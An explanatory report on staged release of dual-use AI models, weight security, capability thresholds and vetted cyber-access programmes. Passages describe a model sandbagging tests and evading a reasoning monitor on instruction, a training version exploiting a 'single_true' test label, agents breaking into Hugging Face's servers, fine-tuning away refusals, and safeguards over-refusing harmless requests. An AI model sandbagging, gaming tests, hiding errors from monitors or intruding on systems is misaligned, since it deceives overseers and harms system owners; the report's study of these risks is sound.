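# Staged release of dual-use AI and the protection of model weights

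## What are model weights, and what does it mean to release a model in stages?

Staged release is the practice of making an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps, to more people or with fewer limits each time. Developers use it mainly for models with dual-use capabilities, which can be used for protection or research but also for attack. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. By staging the release, the developer hopes to give engineers time to finish their repairs. This works only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model, regardless of the developer's access rules. Those rules therefore depend on the security of the computers that store the weights.

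### Why training costs so much and copying so little

A language model consists mainly of an architecture, which specifies the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers used in it. At the start of training, the weights are random and the model produces nonsense. The training program then compares the model's predictions with huge amounts of real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve each prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights hold the model's knowledge and skills, although nobody can read a fact from any single weight. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to the company's *Kimi K3* page.

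The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The final training run is only part of that cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs for its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and producing artificial training data. An earlier Epoch AI study attributed 29 to 49 percent of development cost to staff, 47 to 67 percent to hardware and 2 to 6 percent to energy.

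Copying a trained model requires none of this spending. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one ordinary hard drive and would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed only two other things a thief would need: computing power to run the model, which it estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the structure of the weights.

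That price per token makes the task look easier than it is for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and retraining such models takes substantial computing equipment and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors. RAND notes that a file of several terabytes is also easier to monitor than a small one, whereas an engineer could memorize the architecture and leave with it.

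### What a holder can do that a customer cannot

A closed-weight model runs on computers that its developer or a chosen host controls, so users send requests and never hold the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights. Most developers who publish weights do not release the training code and data, although people often call their models "open source".

Every customer request to a closed-weight model passes through servers where the developer can filter and log it, and the developer can close the customer's account if necessary. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. If those users had run Claude from their own copy of the weights, Anthropic could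 not have seen their requests or cut off their access.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it. The developer's filters and monitoring are usually separate programs on its own servers, so they do not come with the file. The model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but further training (fine-tuning) can overwrite it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. According to Tse and colleagues, an attacker does not need to collect harmful examples for this training, since the intact model can supply them. Once someone shares the altered model, others can download it without repeating the work. CBS News searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for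 "abliterated", the usual label for models stripped of their refusals, and found more than 8,000 entries.

A holder can also retrain the model on private data for a new purpose, connect it to other software so that it acts on its own, and pass the result on. A holder cannot easily supply knowledge that the model never acquired, which is why Tse and colleagues rate removing hazardous material from the training data among the most durable defences. However, a user can still give the model the missing information while it runs.

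A model with closed weights can still be tampered with. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Toh and Jain mention a team that removed a closed model's protections this way. But the developer could detect such an attempt and withdraw the altered model.

### The ladder of release options

Several arrangements fall between a model that only its makers can use and one that anyone can download. The table organizes them by what the developer still controls.

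| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | All use | Everything, including the model's existence as a running system |
| Named partners | A few organisations chosen one by one | Requests from a short list of known users | Safeguards, limits and each partner's access |
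| Trusted access | Users who pass the checks of a standing programme | Requests that it can trace to a vetted user | Entry rules, limits for each class of user, membership |
| General hosted access | Any customer of an app or programming interface | Requests, with less certainty about who sends them | Safeguards for everyone at once, single accounts, the whole service |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Indirect signs, such as altered versions that people post in public | Future versions only |

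Internal use gives the developer the most control and outsiders the least knowledge. Anthropic moved towards internal use in late November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. It also staged internal use by making staff wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stronger risk-assessment rules that would cover models in internal use.

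OpenAI chose named partners for the first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the United States government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). A partner may also get deeper access than any paying customer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes outside testers with black-box access, who see only inputs and outputs, from those with grey-box or white-box access, who see part or all of the model's inner workings. A developer can therefore change the number of users and the depth of their access separately.

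A trusted-access programme replaces the short list with a procedure for admitting vetted users. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to select customers of Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised security work. OpenAI said that all the programme's approved customers would get access within weeks.

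When a developer opens hosted access to the general public, it mostly stops vetting users but keeps control of the model. According to Toh and Jain, a host can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. These powers affect only future use, so a banned user keeps every answer the model has already given.

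Once people download open weights, the developer loses all of these powers over their copies. Hosting sites can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find another copy. Licence terms offer little help. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for military purposes that their licence prohibited. The same report favours an intermediate option for some frontier models, in which only credentialed researchers may download the weights. Fewer people then hold the weights, but each of them can still run the model unseen or pass it on. Supporters of publishing weights argue that the benefits to research, competition and defence justify the loss of control.

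A developer can widen access to a model in stages and can reverse any stage except the last, the release of the full weights. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and released the full weights once it judged its safety evaluations complete. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write.

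### Where the ladder comes from

The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release practices into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. According to the paper, more openness makes outside auditing easier and risk harder to control. Solaiman treated staged release as one of these levels, but the term now more often describes movement from one level to the next, as it does in the table above.

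Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, had already explained why the step from hosted service to download matters so much. A model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can apply to a task. A hosted service lets people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file. The provider must also prevent users from modifying or reproducing the model, or they will remove the restrictions on its use.

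By this standard, Shevlane did not count GPT-2's release as structured access. OpenAI withheld the larger versions for a time, but anyone with a smaller version could use it however they liked, and the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Microsoft researchers had a similar problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies. They published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text, so users couldn't use it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use of the model.

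Both schemes describe choices a developer makes. Toh and Jain would give much of the decision to public bodies, which would sort systems into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work and set the conditions of access for each.

### Dual use in practice

GPT-6 Cyber's ability to find and exploit software flaws can serve both defenders and attackers. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. It says they also used the model to develop working exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Defenders want such exploits as proof that a flaw is serious, but an intruder could use the same code to break in.

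In biology, a model that helps scientists design experiments may speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but it could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Biologists faced a similar problem before they had capable AI models. Laboratories that print DNA to order serve ordinary research, but a customer could order a sequence for a weapon, so, as Shevlane notes, the laboratories must screen orders.

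Screening sometimes blocks legitimate requests and sometimes allows harmful ones. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use closed models, but the safeguards blocked their work because it resembled an attack. They used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

Shevlane adds that a model can be dual-use even if its designers gave it only beneficial functions, because others may be able to modify it for harmful ones. A developer therefore has to consider what others could turn the model into as well as what it does at release.

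### Three things to protect, and three ways to lose them

Theft of a model's weights and misuse of the model are separate risks. RAND's study covers the theft of weights but not the misuse of legitimate services. The two need different safeguards, since a paying customer can misuse a model kept in a perfectly guarded data centre, and strict customer checks don't stop an intruder from copying the weights.

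The model's findings may also need protection. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings about Linux to its maintainers, along with proposed fixes. Until users install such fixes, attackers who obtain a list of the flaws could exploit them, even if the weights stay secure and no customer misuses the model. The list may also be stored on the computers of many people who have no access to the model.

A developer can lose control of a technology through capture, theft or a leak. In capture, an adversary learns from the technology while it is in use, as an army may study a weapon that its enemy has lost on the battlefield. The usual form for AI models is distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This copies part of the model's ability without taking the weights. Any hosted service is exposed to distillation, although the host can cap the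 number of questions. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by groups that wanted to distil its models.

Theft means taking the weights or a discovery without permission, either by breaking in from outside or by using a position inside the organisation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Thefts could have gone undisclosed, since a successful thief would have good reason to stay quiet.

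Model weights leak through carelessness or when someone with legitimate access passes them on. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. An earlier leak interrupted a staged release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI had planned to publish them anyway, but the leak left it less time to find problems while it still controlled the model.

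## How does a developer decide that a capability is too dangerous for general release?

Several large developers decide whether to restrict a model under policies they wrote in advance: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stricter safeguards or limits on release. In September 2026, OpenAI applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to GPT-6 Astra, which became the first model it rated at the highest level for cybersecurity.

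### From a harm to a threshold

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the company can measure it and there is a plausible path from the model to such a harm. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

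Three fields meet these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company also moved nuclear weapons to a secondary list, partly because building one requires fissile material and special equipment, and partly because OpenAI cannot fully study the subject without classified information. A capability can therefore be left off the main list because it is hard to study, not only because it poses little danger.

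Each tracked field has two thresholds, High and Critical. The table gives them for the two fields that matter most for staged release.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
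| Biology and chemistry | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic training who want to make a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| OpenAI's duty | Strong safeguards before release | Strong safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans |

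"Hardened" software has extra protections against attack. An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one the software's maker has not yet discovered, so no fix exists. The High level covers an increase in a familiar danger, such as more ordinary cyberattacks, while the Critical level covers a danger without precedent. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level.

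### Testing the model with its safeguards off

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. If the company plans to publish the weights, its testers should also try retraining the model, as anyone who downloads it could do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. It runs automated tests first, each with a warning score set in advance, and follows them with expert studies where it wants more evidence.

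Refusals can distort a test result considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a 60-question test of the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The warning threshold was 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. The model's real ability probably lies between these figures, so it may or may not reach the threshold. OpenAI used the higher figure as a precaution.

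A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag but not that it would do so unprompted. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret, which weakens any finding that a model falls below a threshold.

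### What the model adds, and what to restrict

In the biology threshold, "counterfactual" means help beyond what a person could get anyway. OpenAI measures this against the tools available in 2021, so a new model can cross the threshold even if a rival's model already offers the same help.

OpenAI considers its rivals at a later stage, when it chooses its safeguards. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause is a concession to the argument that withholding a capability achieves little once attackers can get it elsewhere.

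The framework lists three main protections against malicious users: training the model to refuse, monitoring what people do with it, and limiting access to people the company trusts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee. The advisory group tries to disrupt the release as little as it can, so a dangerous rating tends to lead OpenAI to withhold certain abilities from certain users, and only sometimes to withhold the model from everyone outside the company.

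### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had for some time expected its models to reach the cyber thresholds. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into practice systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. OpenAI began planning as if every new model could reach the High threshold. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

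On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the previous night, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including better protection and encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent that acts through software tools.

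The precautions slowed development. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

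OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. This was among the least informative results behind the rating, because some of the flaws were old enough that they could have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one recalled from memory. OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data, and the model's success rate was 31.5 percent. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

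The strongest evidence came from supervised attacks on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, but no ideas or directions. The model could also search the web and run up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours, it had found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer hosting the browser. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of a hardened operating system.

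Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, gave a more mixed account. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included finding a severe flaw in a widely used cloud database. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, so its results are not directly comparable with those OpenAI reported. Still, the definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI described in detail covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had good evidence of a large increase in ability, but it had to interpret its definition fairly broadly to reach the rating.

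On 3 September OpenAI began a broad release of Astra with full cyber safeguards, but at first it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Under these safeguards, Astra with standard access completed 2.4 percent of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92 percent. In a broader test of advanced cyber work, even vetted users got full answers to only 3.5 percent of requests. OpenAI thus released the model while withholding most of the ability that had led to its Critical rating.

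The release also exposed a gap in the 2025 framework, which contains no standard for Critical safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work. The company paused some of Astra's development, continued the rest under tighter controls, and then judged that these controls reduced the risk enough for release. Outsiders can read about the individual measures but have no Critical standard in the framework to compare them with.

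### The same model in biology

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, as it had earlier models. Astra scored above the warning mark on three of the four tests for that level after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. One of the three covered problems in virology experiments. Astra scored 56 percent on it before the adjustment, compared with an average of 22 percent among 36 expert virologists. OpenAI said laboratory studies with human participants might still change its conclusion, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out.

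OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction for the Critical level, and at least three of them included unpublished data. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four.

| Test | What the model had to predict | Warning score | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid | How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 | How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
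| Coronavirus–ACE2 | Which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid | Which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria and in its host's DNA | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

This evidence is much less direct than the evidence on cybersecurity. OpenAI could ask Astra to break into a real browser in a closed laboratory, but no responsible tester would ask a model to design a pathogen and then build it to see whether it works. The tests therefore measure related skills on safer material. OpenAI acknowledged difficulty in setting the warning scores and based several of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. An older test, which OpenAI was retiring, had a simpler fault. Models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, and some versions of Astra in training worked out from a label in the test software,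 which contained the phrase "single_true", that each question had only one right answer.

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks, also tested Astra before release. Astra achieved the highest score SecureBio has recorded so far on a virology test. It also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a test of ways to evade screening, although SecureBio's experts doubted the method would work reliably in practice.

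### Why vetted users get exploits but not weapons biology

OpenAI runs trusted-access programmes in biology and cybersecurity, and both monitor use and block the most dangerous requests. Approved security researchers can get a working exploit, and OpenAI later offered some of them GPT-6 Cyber. Approved biologists can get help with some dual-use laboratory work that ordinary users cannot, but they can't get the equivalent of an exploit, which would be a working design for a weapon.

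Part of the explanation is that almost every organisation runs software that someone has to defend, while far fewer people have a good reason to work with dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's rules fit this difference, since individuals can apply for cyber access but the biology programme serves organisations. Defenders also need exploits to judge which flaws to repair first, whereas vaccine developers seldom need to make a pathogen more dangerous.

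Defenders can also repair software quickly. After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and propose repairs, then sent them to the software's maintainers. A new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. Finally, the worst outcomes differ in scale. OpenAI warns in its framework that a new pathogen could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences. Its worst cyber scenarios for Astra are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

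These arguments justify more caution in biology, but they don't show that the cyber release was safe. A patch protects only those who install it, and the operators of hospital equipment and industrial machinery may take years to do so. An attack on either could kill someone. OpenAI also assumes that a biological attacker would need repeated, detailed help over many steps, which would give it several chances to stop the work by refusing requests or banning accounts. In cybersecurity, one good answer may be enough, because an attacker can use the same exploit on every machine with the flaw.

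Caution in biology also hinders scientists with harmless questions. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 83 percent of the requests they were meant to refuse, up from 66 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent.

### How much the developer's judgement can bear

The main weakness of this method is that developers grade themselves. OpenAI writes the thresholds, chooses most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". It also raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity.

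A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that the wording of OpenAI's framework can be read in different ways. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts argued in February 2026 that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, which they believed a High cyber rating required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The framework gives each side some support, because it lists the safeguards without this condition but mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk they address.

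OpenAI had incomplete evidence in both cases but drew opposite conclusions. It tightened its controls on Astra before it had proof of a dangerous ability, because it could not rule one out. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it held that the extra safeguards did not apply because nobody had demonstrated the further ability. A developer can also use "cannot rule out" as a reason to continue most of the work, by treating the danger as unconfirmed. A threshold policy would constrain developers more if it stated who has the burden of proof.

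Commercial pressure complicates the judgement further. A developer has a reason to rate its models low, because a high rating delays release, adds monitoring costs and leads to safeguards that interrupt paying customers. But customers and investors can also take a high rating as a sign that a model is unusually capable, so the developer has some reason to rate it high. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

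OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the company's pauses in training and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) deep access to its models and internal systems. ITPro's account of their tasks suggests that they will mostly study whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch those that do not. That would leave the rating of dangerous capabilities largely to OpenAI and the testers it invites before each release.

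OpenAI also argues that one developer cannot bear the burden of caution alone. It paused training without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and in December 2026 it proposed shared capability limits across the industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a limit. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this. It suggested basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that such scores are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

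## Who gets a restricted model first, and how are they checked?

Developers that restrict a model usually give it first to organisations that maintain widely used software, and later to security professionals who pass identity and security checks. This policy, called differential access, aims to block misuse and also to give defenders stronger capabilities than potential attackers, or to give defenders those capabilities earlier. If a developer gives nobody access to a model that finds software flaws, attackers may still steal it, build their own or use a slightly less capable open-weight model, leaving defenders without a comparable tool.

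### Matching the capability to the defender

Differential access takes three main forms. For low-risk capabilities, a developer can promote access by making the model widely available, perhaps with open weights, and by offering defenders discounts or technical help. For riskier capabilities, it can manage access by checking users and setting different limits for each class. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would let a criminal gang mount attacks as sophisticated as a state's, it can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few defenders. In the strictest version, only the developer or a government runs the model, and other organisations can ask that operator to carry out test attacks on their systems.

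Developers can rate a model's danger on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from no cybersecurity skill (0) through practitioner (3) and expert (4) to a well-resourced state (6). A model's rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 5 at finding flaws is rated 5 even if it scores only 2 in another area.

The developer then rates the defenders on criticality and maturity. Criticality is the harm that would follow if attackers broke into the organisation. Maturity is the organisation's ability to use the model well and keep it from people who would misuse it.

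| Defender | Criticality | Maturity | Suitable access to a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of operating systems, cloud providers, large security firms | High | High | First in line, with few safeguards |
| Power and water utilities | High | Low | Mostly through suppliers and security firms |
| Independent researchers, universities | Lower | High | Partial, such as help with proving that a flaw is real but not with planning an attack |
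| Everyone else | Lower | Lower | Ordinary access with full safeguards |

Suppose a level 5 model can find unknown flaws and write exploits for them. A large security firm has specialists who can check the results, and it can apply what it learns to hundreds of clients. A small water utility may have old control equipment and nobody who understands AI. If it had access, an attacker could use the model by stealing an employee's password. The utility may not need such a model. Attackers broke into Israeli water systems in 2020 through poorly protected remote-control pages exposed to the internet, without needing a major software flaw. The utility would gain more from a simple tool that lists its devices and flags unexpected connections. The security firm could use the powerful model to test the utility's systems, but the utility would then depend on the firm and have to pay it.

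### Anthropic's partners and its three tiers

Anthropic came close to denial by default with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It launched *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April 2026 to give the model only to selected defenders. The eleven outside partners were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), three makers of devices or chips (Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom), three networking and security companies (Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

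Members could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws and run penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and expected members to share what they learned as far as they could. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

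On 6 October 2026 Anthropic introduced a standing procedure with three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers |
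| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

Anthropic checks who the applicant is and what work they do. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show a recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide recent evidence of its work. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

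Other requirements make it harder for an outsider to take over an approved account. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at login, and organisations must replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) every seven days. From 15 December 2026, organisations must use a login method that resists phishing, and they can no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can enforce the rules on keys through its own software, but organisations attest to many of the other controls themselves.

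Anthropic reviews each new applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the United States government. In all three tiers, it forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and damage to the physical world. It requires members to let it retain their data by default, so that automated systems can flag suspicious use and staff can review the flags. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. If an organisation exceeds its user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose the programme's capabilities until it is back within the limit.

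Under these rules, the water utility would normally apply for Defense Access and the security firm for Red Team Access. The firm would need separate approval to use the model for the utility. The firm's own staff would have to operate the model, and the utility would receive only the finished results.

### How one model can have different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit dangerous work, so Anthropic can offer it more broadly, while Mythos is for vetted users. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of dangerous work and can interrupt it. Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards according to the user's tier but leaves the biology safeguards in place.

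These safeguards can have little effect on the model's performance at other work. On a test of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened.

OpenAI lets approved users change the safeguards for a single request. In its coding tool, Codex, they can turn on a Daybreak setting that reduces refusals. According to OpenAI's instructions, software that uses GPT-6.1 Terra, another OpenAI model, gets the standard safeguards unless it requests the Daybreak ones. A team can therefore keep the standard safeguards for routine work.

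Refusals that a model has learned in training are harder to switch off than external filters. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with all its safeguards on, and 2.0 percent after OpenAI removed the external filters for vetted defenders. The filters made almost no difference because the model itself refused nearly all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 percent.

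### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

This difference explains why OpenAI has two tiers. It introduced Daybreak in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), and described the two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards for reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking fixes. Daybreak Red provides models trained for cybersecurity, which can also help with exploits and authorised attacks. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue and requires separate approval for Red.

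Both tiers accept individuals and organisations. Individuals must be at least 18, and since 1 September 2026 they have had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. A company may undergo an organisation-wide check instead of individual identity checks. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This last criterion can favour a lone researcher who repairs widely used software.

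Users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI asks for legal attestations and monitors use. OpenAI lets independent researchers apply for Daybreak Red, whereas Anthropic admits only organisations to its two offensive tiers.

### The terms for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to an initial group of customers. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and the security company Calif were among the first to use it. Customers approved for Daybreak Red but outside that group had to start with the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI opened to all of Daybreak Red that day, The Indian Express reported.

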